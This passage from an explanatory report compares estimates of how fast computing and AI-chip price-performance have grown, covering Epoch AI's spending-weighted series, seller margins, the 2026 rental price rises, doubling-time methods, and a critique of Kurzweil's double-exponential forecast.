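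The other explanation, which he considers more important, is that people buy computers for more than computing. Much of the Dell's $809 price was for disk drives, ports, software and a case. If the processor accounts for a quarter of a computer's price and gets 57.5 percent cheaper a year, while everything else gets 10 percent cheaper, the price of the whole computer falls about 22 percent a year, which is within the range of the official computer indexes.

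Two other results in Nordhaus's comparison support this second explanation. The official index for semiconductors, which covers chips but not the rest of the computer, fell 50.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, close to Nordhaus's rates. Paul Chwelos included performance in his study, along with features such as network connectivity and compatibility, but his index still fell 20 percentage points a year more slowly than Nordhaus's.

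A hedonic index for whole computers is a reasonable guide to what office buyers get for their money, but it will understate progress for an AI developer who mainly needs arithmetic.

### Epoch AI's spending-weighted series

For AI chips, Epoch AI's 2026 series measures the performance of what buyers actually bought. For each quarter, it calculates:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip × units sold) / Σ (price of chip × units sold)

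The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance is measured as Total Processing Performance, in bit-operations per second. The formula is equivalent to an average weighted by spending, so a chip that accounts for half of the quarter's spending gets half of the weight. A very cheap chip that few people buy hardly affects the result.

An H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000 delivers 6.1 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent $32 billion on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Per dollar, the GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much as the H100, and the GB200 nearly 1.8 times as much. With the other chips included, the average that quarter was 1.4 × 10^12, up from 5.6 × 10^11 at the start of 2023. The table uses Epoch AI's data to show the average in five of the twelve quarters.

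| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Share spent on Blackwell | Bit-operations per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 5.9 × 10^11 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 7.8 × 10^11 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 1.4 × 10^12 |

The series was nearly flat until buyers began switching to Blackwell in late 2024. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Over ten years, that range would mean a gain of between 22-fold and 159-fold.

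The shape of the curve also affects the estimate. Growth from the first quarter to the last averages about 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series stayed low for so long before it rose.

Inflation explains a small part of the growth. The rate is 45 percent in current dollars. Epoch AI assumes that most chips keep the same price throughout, so they get slightly cheaper each quarter in constant dollars. The GB200's performance per dollar rises about 2 percent between late 2024 and late 2025 for this reason alone.

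Trade rules also affect the average. In the first quarter of 2025, about a tenth of spending went on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US limits on exports to China. It offered a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 9 percent higher.

### Seller margins

A chip's price depends on what the seller can charge as well as on what the chip costs to make. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after production costs:

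price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia spends around $6,400 to make each chip. At a margin of 80 percent, the chip sells for $32,000. If competition pushed the margin down to 60 percent, the price would halve and performance per dollar would double. A trend line would show this as 1.7 years of progress, even though the technology had not changed.

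The estimate leaves out research, software and networking. Nvidia probably also earns lower margins on the larger systems in which it sells most of these chips. Nvidia reported a company-wide gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from 73.4 percent a year earlier. It expects 71 to 72 percent in the following quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

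Google and Amazon used their own AI chips or rented them out during this period rather than selling them, so Epoch AI counts what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. For Google's TPU v6e, that is about $4,100, which includes a margin of around 60 percent for the chip company Broadcom but no margin for Google. At this price, the TPU v6e offers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. If Google sold it at a 75 percent margin, it would cost $16,400 and offer only 1.5 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, which is less than Nvidia's GB300 offers.

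Procurement costs have raised the level of the series more than its growth rate. Repeating the calculation with only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately lowers the final average by 8 percent, but growth is still 48 percent a year. That could change as Google's share grows. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If buyers move money from Nvidia's chips to chips counted at procurement cost, the average will rise even if no chip gets cheaper. Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers at prices that include its margin.

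### When computation became more expensive

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, just before prices began to rise. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip was no faster, so a dollar bought 28 percent less computation than five months earlier.

Rents for newer chips rose even more. By October 2026, they had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200, according to market data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, the B200's increase reversed nearly two years of progress for people renting that chip. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed rate of depreciation.

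The size of the increase depends on the source. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis explains that providers change their advertised prices only occasionally, often after contract prices have moved.

Demand for AI services drove much of the rise, but memory also became scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory would reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent.

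Purchase prices rose as well. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, cost about $8,565 when it launched in March 2025 and later $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027. Epoch AI's series mostly keeps each chip's price fixed, so an analyst who extends it into 2026 the same way could miss increases like this one.

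Moving to a newer chip did not fully protect renters from rising prices. At Akash Network's August prices of $3.38 for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, the B200 offered about 25 percent more peak 16-bit speed per dollar. But the H100's rent had risen by about a third since January, so someone who switched from an H100 in January to a B200 in August got slightly less peak speed per dollar, although this comparison combines two sets of prices.

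Companies that run language models got much more for their money by switching from the H100 to the B300. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best GB300 system produced about 17 times as much text per chip as the best H100 system, with both using 8-bit numbers. In August the B300 rented for 2.4 times as much as the H100. If the B300 performs like the GB300, each dollar spent renting it bought roughly seven times as much text as a dollar spent renting the H100.

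## How fast price-performance has grown, and why studies disagree

Published doubling times for price-performance range from under one year to more than twenty. They differ partly because computing improved much faster in some decades than in others, and partly because analysts choose different machines, years and methods of fitting a trend.

### Fitting a line

Most analysts use a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the dots on a logarithmic chart:

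ln(price-performance) = *a* + *b* × year + error

The best line is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its slope *b* is the yearly growth rate in natural logarithms, so the doubling time is 0.693 / *b*. With base-10 logarithms, the slope is 2.3 times smaller and the doubling time is 0.301 / *b*.

A plain regression counts every model once, whether its maker sold a hundred or a million. Machines from the first and last years affect the slope most, and a machine from the average year has no effect on it.

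Measuring more machines makes the estimate more precise. In its 2022 study of 470 GPUs, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 of those GPUs that machine-learning researchers had used, the interval was 1.54 to 3.13 years. These intervals account only for random scatter in the data, not for possible errors in the prices or the possibility that the analyst picked unusual machines.

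One straight line also assumes one growth rate for the whole period. A spline relaxes this by letting the line bend at dates the analyst chooses, called knots, as long as the pieces still join up. Nordhaus put a knot every ten years from 1945 to 1995 and fitted the cost of computing for 235 of his 253 devices:

ln(cost) = *a* + *b*₀ × year + *b*₁ × D1945 + *b*₂ × D1955 + … + error

D1945 is zero until 1945 and then counts the years since. The slope is *b*₀ before 1945 and *b*₀ + *b*₁ from 1945 to 1955, and each later knot adds one more coefficient. An added coefficient near zero means the slope barely changed at that knot.

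| Period | Change in slope at the knot | Standard error | Yearly change in cost (natural log) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | – | – | −0.6% | No clear trend |
| 1945–55 | −44.5 | 6.5 | −45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–65 | +2.6 | 10.8 | −42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | +6.2 | 9.8 | −36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | +14.7 | 7.8 | −21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | −52.7 | 8.3 | −74.3% | 0.9 years |
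| 1995–2006 | +13.5 | 11.4 | −60.8% | 1.1 years |

After ten years, a dollar buys about nine times as much computing at the 1975–85 rate and nearly 1,700 times as much at the 1985–95 rate.

Only the changes in growth rate at 1945 and 1985 are clearly larger than chance would produce. The apparent slowdown after 1995 is little more than one standard error, so these data cannot show whether progress slowed then. Nordhaus also searched for the single year that best divides slow growth from fast and found 1944, though the neighbouring years fit almost as well.

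His prewar data are thin. He and Weese collected figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates of a machine's speed could differ by a factor of three. Even so, he estimates that the total improvement from a skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s was perhaps tenfold. After 1945, a tenfold gain took about five years.

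The slow decade after 1975 is harder to interpret. When Nordhaus compared the median machine of each decade instead of fitting a spline, costs fell 31 percent a year from the 1960s to the 1970s and 29 percent a year from the 1970s to the 1980s. By this measure, the slowdown was longer and milder, with a doubling time of at most 2.4 years. He left its timing and cause open.

One possible cause is a change in the kinds of machine sampled. His median machine of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s and had half as much memory, presumably because small personal computers had joined the mainframes and minicomputers. A trend line fitted to all of them reflects both technical progress and a shift in what manufacturers were selling.

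Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, describes the same decades without any slowdown, with a doubling time that never lengthened.

### How much data the long series share

AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, compares four long series in its review *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Three of them measure machine instructions or something close to them, and these agree well for the period since the 1940s. Price-performance grew tenfold about every 5 years in Nordhaus's 2001 draft and in a series by Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), and every 5.6 years in one by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008).

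The first two agree partly because they share data. Much of Nordhaus's early data came from Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by Koh and Magee, which also came largely from Moravec. If Moravec misjudged the speed of a 1950s mainframe, the mistake probably appears in all of these charts. For this reason, AI Impacts recommended that someone check Moravec's data.

Sandberg and Bostrom used a different list, compiled by John McCallum, so their result is a better test. But McCallum's list is also one of the main sources for Nordhaus's 2007 article, so those two series overlap as well, especially for later machines.

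Sandberg and Bostrom found that price-performance grew faster when measured in MIPS than in FLOP/s. MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2), equivalent to doubling times of 1.7 and 2.3 years. They estimated that a computer's FLOP/s rises as its MIPS to the power of 0.89. By that relationship, a tenfold gain in MIPS every 5.6 years implies a tenfold gain in FLOP/s every 6.3 years, which accounts for about a third of the gap between 5.6 and 7.7 years. The rest may come from the sample, because the FLOP/s series includes only computers with a floating-point rating.

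AI Impacts concluded that price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. The long-run rate was slower, though this figure is sometimes mistaken for it. Over 70 years, tenfold growth every four years would add up to 17.5 orders of magnitude, compared with 14 for MIPS and 9 for FLOP/s at their long-run rates.

### Record-setting, typical and widely used machines

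An analyst can plot the best machine available at each date, every machine on the market, or the machines that people used. Epoch AI tried all three on its GPU data, using the same measure and years.

| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best value each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 34-fold |
| All models | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 68-fold |
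| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 150-fold |

The best-value GPUs improved more slowly than the rest, so the typical GPU was catching up with them. A buyer who always chose the best-value GPU would have gained half as much over the period as the main trend suggests.

The fast growth among machine-learning GPUs probably reflects a change in which chips researchers bought more than faster improvement in the chips themselves. Epoch AI found that the older GPUs in this group were middling value for their time, while the newest were among the best. As their budgets grew, researchers had moved from ordinary chips to leading ones, and that move appears in a trend line as hardware progress. With only 26 chips, the difference from the main trend could also be chance. Epoch AI's best single estimate was a doubling time of 2.5 years, and it considered anything below two or above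 three years implausible.

Our World in Data has the same problem, because its chart includes only GPUs used to train models with over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and GPUs built for machine learning. Epoch AI's database of over 180 AI chips has a similar rule, accepting chips used to train a notable model or rented out by a major cloud company for machine learning. A chip can qualify years after its release, once someone has chosen it, and chips that proved poor value may never qualify.

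Tracking record-setting machines raises a different problem, because a mistake that makes a chip look too cheap can make it a false record. AI Impacts ran into this in a second review, which covered 2011 to 2017. The best values among GPUs in a public benchmark collection appeared one year and vanished the next, which should not happen with real hardware. AI Impacts instead tracked the 95th percentile of the 50 best-value GPUs, where price-performance doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

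A second dataset, of peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices, gave a similar answer. The best-value chips had improved by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, which is a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts warned that its researchers had found many errors only because a result looked unbelievable. Any remaining errors would tend to be ones that gave believable results.

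A tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years looks like a sharp slowdown from one every four years. Choosing best-value chips explains only a little of the difference. In Epoch AI's data, that choice lengthens the tenfold time from 8.2 years to 9.8, but even 8.2 years is about twice the earlier figure of four.

### Start and end years

The measured rate also depends on the start and end dates. In Nordhaus's data, computing costs fell 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980, again in natural logarithms, so a trend line that starts in 1980 is much steeper than one that starts in 1945. Short series are even more sensitive to the choice of dates. Epoch AI's spending-weighted estimate is 49 percent growth a year, but the performance per dollar of chips bought each year rose 23 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 91 percent from 2024 to 2025.

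Some published growth rates use only the first and last data points. One of the four series in AI Impacts' 2015 review is a Wikipedia table of the cheapest way to buy a billion FLOP/s. In the table, the price fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude in the 18 years after 1997, or tenfold every 3.2 years. AI Impacts could not confirm the last entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than anything it could find on sale. If that entry is ten times too low, the rate since 1997 becomes tenfold every 3.8 years. The same correction slows the table's 54-year trend less, from tenfold every 3.9 years to tenfold every 4.2.

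### Processors after 2000

Nordhaus's data end in 2006, around the time ordinary processors stopped getting faster the way they had before. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, the economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended his approach to 2022 for CPUs, the general-purpose processors at the centre of most computers. They matched SPEC benchmark scores to chip prices and fitted a spline with knots at 2005 and 2015.

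They report declines in cost of 19.5, 9.0 and 1.4 percent a year for the three periods, calculated with base-10 logarithms. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, which would make the first figure 44.9. A reader who compared 19.5 directly with his 60.8 for 1995–2006 would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed to a third of its earlier rate.

| | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs: published rate (base 10) | 19.5 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
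| CPUs: growth in performance per dollar | 57% a year | 23% a year | 3% a year |
| CPUs: doubling time | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21.5 years |
| GPUs: published rate (base 10) | – | 14.2 | 8.1 |
| GPUs: growth in performance per dollar | – | 39% a year | 21% a year |
| GPUs: doubling time | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The GPU series starts in 2006.

Coyle and Hampton placed their first knot at 2005 because of the end of Dennard scaling, a pattern named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. For decades, a smaller transistor used proportionally less power. The power a transistor needs for switching is roughly its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor:

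- It takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast.
- Its power is (1 / 1.4) × (1 / 1.4²) × 1.4, or about half of what it was.

The chip then has twice the transistors and a 40 percent faster clock, but uses no more power. This stopped working around 2004, when lowering voltages any further would have let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. Each new generation still brought more transistors, but running them faster would have overheated the chip. Clock speeds stalled, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

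SPEC's benchmarks reflect this change. Its speed tests measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and its rate tests measure how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores raise rate scores much more than speed scores. After 2005, speed scores grew more slowly, while rate scores kept growing at their earlier pace until about 2015. By Coyle and Hampton's slopes, performance per dollar rose by a factor of more than 400 on the rate tests from 2000 to 2022, but only 15 to 22 on the speed tests.

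The end of rising clock speeds cannot explain the whole slowdown. In the idealised example, each generation used to multiply speed by 2.8 (twice the transistors, each 1.4 times as fast), and afterwards by only 2. That would lengthen the doubling time by half, from 1.5 years to about 2.3, but Coyle and Hampton measured 3.4 years. Another reason is that many programs cannot use extra cores efficiently. Prices probably rose too, since performance per dollar grew much more slowly after 2005 even on the rate tests, where performance kept growing at the same pace.

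The figure for 2015–22 is much weaker evidence. It is an average of four benchmarks that disagree with each other:

| Benchmark | Published rate, 2015–22 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-number arithmetic, rate | 5.1 | 5.9 years |
| Floating-point arithmetic, rate | 4.2 | 7.2 years |
| Whole-number arithmetic, speed | 2.4 (not distinguishable from zero) | 12.5 years |
| Floating-point arithmetic, speed | −6.1 | None: performance per dollar fell 13% a year |

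Without the last benchmark, the average doubling time drops from 21.5 years to 7.7. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing raised the price of chips with good floating-point performance, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised it further. Neither would mean the technology had got worse. Their sample also consists mostly of high-end servers, and some of their prices appear to come from Amazon and eBay listings.

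When growth is this slow, small errors in the estimated rate produce large differences in doubling time. The 95 percent interval for the average runs from 0.3 to 2.5, which corresponds to doubling times of 12 to 93 years.

### Adding GPUs to the index

By 2022, much of the world's heavy computing had moved from CPUs to GPUs, so an index of CPUs alone misses some of the progress. Coyle and Hampton wanted to combine the two in one index, but they had no data on how much computing each kind of chip did, so they tried three assumptions about the split.

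| GPU share of the index | Share at the end | Published rate, 2015–22 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CPUs only) | 0% | 1.4 | 21.5 years |
| 1% in 2006, growing 10% a year | 5% | 1.9 | 16.2 years |
| Same as among the top 500 supercomputers | 45% | 5.9 | 5.1 years |
| 1% in 2006, growing 30% a year | 50% | 8.3 | 3.6 years |

The assumed share changes the doubling time by a factor of more than four. The fastest combined index even improves slightly faster than GPUs alone, at 8.3 compared with 8.1. This can happen because the index reflects both falling GPU costs and the shift of computing from CPUs to GPUs, whose cost had already fallen further since 2006. An economist measuring what computing costs society would count that shift as a real saving. But the saving ends once everyone has switched, so the rate may not hold if a forecaster carries it forward.

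The GPU figures come from the 470 chips that Epoch AI had already studied, so they are not independent evidence, but they show how much the estimated doubling time depends on the choice of curve. A single straight line gives a doubling time of 2.5 years for the whole period, while a line that can change slope at 2015 gives 2.1 years before and 3.7 years after. The change in slope is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The later rate is still uncertain, and its interval corresponds to doubling times of 2.7 to 6 years.

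### The estimates side by side

In 2024, before publishing its spending-weighted series, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips were becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. That estimate used each GPU's share of the server price and adjusted for inflation with a price index for the data industry. The newer estimate of 49 percent uses chip prices alone, gives more weight to chips that sold well, and starts in 2023. Because the methods differ so much, the rise from 30 to 49 percent is not evidence that progress sped up.

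| Study | Measure | Sample | Period | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Chained performance index | 235 devices | 1945–55 | 1.5 |
| | | | 1975–85 | 3.2 |
| | | | 1985–95 | 0.9 |
| | | | 1995–2006 | 1.1 |
| Moravec | MIPS | About 150 computers | 1950s–1970s | 2.0 |
| | | | Late 1990s | 1.0 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | McCallum's list | 1940s–2000s | 1.7 |
| | FLOP/s | McCallum's list | 1940s–2000s | 2.3 |
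| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | Largely Moravec's list, extended | 1940–2014 | 1.6 |
| AI Impacts, 2015 | MIPS or FLOP/s | Four earlier series | About 1990–2015 | 1.2 |
| AI Impacts, second review | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | Best-value GPUs | 2011–17 | 3.0–4.8 |
| Coyle and Hampton | SPEC benchmarks | CPUs, mostly in servers | 2000–05 | 1.5 |
| | | | 2005–15 | 3.4 |
| | | | 2015–22 | 21.5 |
| | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | 470 GPUs | 2006–15 | 2.1 |
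| | | | 2015–21 | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | All 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | 2.5 |
| | | 26 used in machine learning | 2006–21 | 2.1 |
| | | 57 best-value | 2006–21 | 3.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Performance of leading AI chips | Nvidia servers, price per GPU | Up to 2024 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Peak bit-operations per second | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–25 | 1.7 |

Some differences between periods, such as the take-off in the 1940s, are too large for any choice of method to explain. A threefold error in the figures for the oldest machines would be tiny next to the trillionfold growth that followed. The acceleration after 1985 is also well supported, because Sandberg and Bostrom found it in MIPS per dollar too, although the two studies share some data.

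CPU progress also slowed after 2005. All four SPEC benchmarks show the slowdown, and the end of Dennard scaling explains much of it. The rate of progress after 2015 is much less certain because the estimate depends heavily on one benchmark.

Studies of the same years disagree mostly because they use different methods. For GPUs between 2006 and 2021, changing only the sample moves the doubling time from 2.1 to 3 years. The number format can matter even more. Epoch AI cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI doubts the last figure, which it suspects is based on only nine data points.

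The number format also affects whether growth in GPU price-performance appears to have slowed after 2015. Coyle and Hampton used 32-bit speed because, they argue, trends are similar across formats. They rely on Epoch AI's estimate for 16-bit numbers, but it covers only 91 GPUs, and its interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years is wide enough to hide a large difference. Nvidia also began adding matrix units to its chips after 2015, and ordinary 32-bit speed leaves these out.

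The growth in price-performance from Nvidia's P100 to its GB300 depends heavily on which arithmetic is counted. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. If matrix units and narrow number formats are counted, performance rose 200-fold, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose only eightfold, which is a gain per dollar of less than 50%, a rate at which doubling would take about 17 years. AI developers' programs run mainly on the matrix units, so for them this comparison shows no sign of a slowdown.

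## The claim that progress in computing accelerates

The growth rates in the last section come from straight lines on a logarithmic chart, or from a few straight segments joined together. Kurzweil instead fitted a curve that keeps bending upward on such a chart. In his double exponential trend, price-performance and its growth rate both grow exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. His forecasts for the middle of this century depend almost entirely on this acceleration.

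### Why Kurzweil expects acceleration

The argument starts with the feedback that occurs when computers help engineers design better computers. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and built them by hand, but by 2004 they used computers to work out many details of the next generation's design. He adds that the effects of innovations multiply. If a faster circuit and a better processor layout each double a machine's speed, together they quadruple it.

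As computing becomes more cost-effective, companies spend more on improving it, which strengthens the feedback. Kurzweil believes this extra spending turns exponential growth into double exponential growth.

Kurzweil also has to explain why progress would not stop when a technology reaches its limits. A single technology usually follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as engineers approach those limits. He counts five technologies in computing so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one reached its limits, he argues, another replaced it. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and that another technology would continue the trend.

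A series of S-curves does not have to accelerate. Suppose each technology improves price-performance 1,000-fold before it levels off. If a new one arrives every 15 years, the long-run trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of 1.5 years. It bends upward only if new technologies arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, or if each brings a larger gain than the last.

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the time between major technological shifts was halving every decade. Computing has not followed that pattern. It moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits in about twenty years. Integrated circuits appeared around 1958, and all leading AI chips are still integrated circuits 68 years later.

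*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* finds newer handovers by dividing integrated circuits into types. Intel's processors gave way to Nvidia's GPUs, which are now giving way to chips designed only for neural networks. With a definition that loose, an analyst can nearly always find a new technology after the fact. The highest dot on that chart is a prediction for 2026 of what the chip company Mythic could achieve with a more modern manufacturing process, not a machine that anyone had built.

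Not every exhausted technology is replaced by a new one, either. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay that checks Kurzweil's forecasts after twenty years, notes that the fastest means of transport has hardly sped up in the 70 years since jet airliners arrived. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues more broadly that he picked technologies that fit his law and left out the many that do not.

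### The equations

Kurzweil turned the argument into mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He uses *V* for price-performance, *W* for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for constants. He begins with two assumptions:

- *V* = *c*₁*W* (price-performance is proportional to knowledge)
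- d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V* (knowledge grows at a rate proportional to price-performance)

Substituting the first into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. The more knowledge there is, the faster it grows, so:

*W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*)

This is ordinary exponential growth, at the constant rate *c*₁*c*₂. Feedback alone therefore produces no acceleration. To get it, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing, *N*, and assumes that these grow exponentially too:

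- *N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)
- d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*

The growth rate of knowledge is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃ / *c*₄) e^(*c*₄*t*)]

The result depends on the assumption that new knowledge never becomes harder to find. The growth rate of knowledge, d*W*/d*t*, can be modeled as proportional to *W* raised to some power *a*, which is exactly 1 in Kurzweil's basic model. If *a* is 0.9, knowledge eventually grows only as the tenth power of time, which is slower than any exponential. If *a* is 1.1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considers values above 1 but sets them aside because matter and energy appear to be finite, and he does not consider values below 1.

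Some evidence suggests that chip design got harder. Moore reported in 1979 that the labour needed to design integrated circuits was growing exponentially and that, with wage inflation, the cost of that labour was doubling every two years. At least part of the extra money was therefore needed just to keep up the existing pace.

The assumption about resources fits Kurzweil's own data poorly. In the curve he fitted to the twentieth century, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a hundred years, which in his model requires resources to grow by only 1.2 percent a year. But he estimated spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, and a century earlier there was hardly a computing industry. If resources had grown by even 5 percent a year, the doubling time in his model would have fallen from four years in 1900 to eleven days in 2000.

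The obvious fix is to assume that extra spending has sharply diminishing returns. The growth rate could still rise, but only while spending kept growing exponentially. If spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

Kurzweil offers a second derivation that does not involve spending. He argues that the value of a network such as the internet to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, and adds a similar term to the growth of knowledge:

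d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

This also leads to a double exponential, roughly *W* = exp(e^*t*). The result depends entirely on the logarithmic term, which comes from an analogy with the internet. Kurzweil gives no measurement that connects the term to knowledge about building computers.

### The fitted formula and its dates

For the forecast itself, Kurzweil fitted a formula to the machines on his chart. It gives *S*, the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

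*S* = 10^(6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11.00)

For 2023, the fraction 20.40 / 6.00 is 3.4, and 3.4 to the power 1.23 is 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives 16.03, so *S* is about 1.1 × 10^16. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the curve in each year.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
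| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

The formula yields Kurzweil's dates. He equates one human brain with 10^16 calculations per second and expects $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. Around 2037, one cent would buy the same amount, which is 10^21 for $1,000. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy 10^26, enough for ten billion brains.

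These dates depend heavily on how sharply the curve bends, which the twentieth-century data do little to determine. The constant 11.00 controls the bend. Raising it to 20, and adjusting the other two constants to keep the curve's values in 1900 and 2000 the same, makes the bend gentler.

| Curve | 1900 | 1950 | 2000 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 10^−5 | 10^0.1 | 10^9.4 | 10^16.0 | 10^26.2 |
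| Gentler bend | 10^−5 | 10^1.0 | 10^9.4 | 10^14.3 | 10^20.9 |
| Straight line | 10^−5 | 10^2.2 | 10^9.4 | 10^12.7 | 10^16.5 |

In 1950 the first two curves differ by a factor of about nine. Machines of the same period can easily differ by that much, so it would be hard to choose between those curves from the data. By 2049 the curves differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

An upward bend can also come from a single increase in the growth rate, such as the one Nordhaus dated to about 1944. A smooth curve fitted to data from before and after that increase bends upward and keeps bending in the forecast, even if the growth rate has been steady ever since.

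### Tuomi's doubts about the data

The innovation researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), checked popular versions of Moore's law against the record and concluded that they had never been accurate. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a chip with about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000, and doubling every two years would have produced one with 52 million. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million.

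Tuomi also found that the pace varied. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. The counts then jumped when Intel began putting more memory on the same chip as the processor.

Another problem is how to date a chip. Memory chips that held 16 kilobits were on sale in 1976, but dating them by the number shipped puts them in about 1983. If price-performance doubles every year, moving a chip seven years on a chart has the same effect as changing its value by a factor of 128. Tuomi notes that most charts of Moore's law are presented without an explanation of how the chips were dated.

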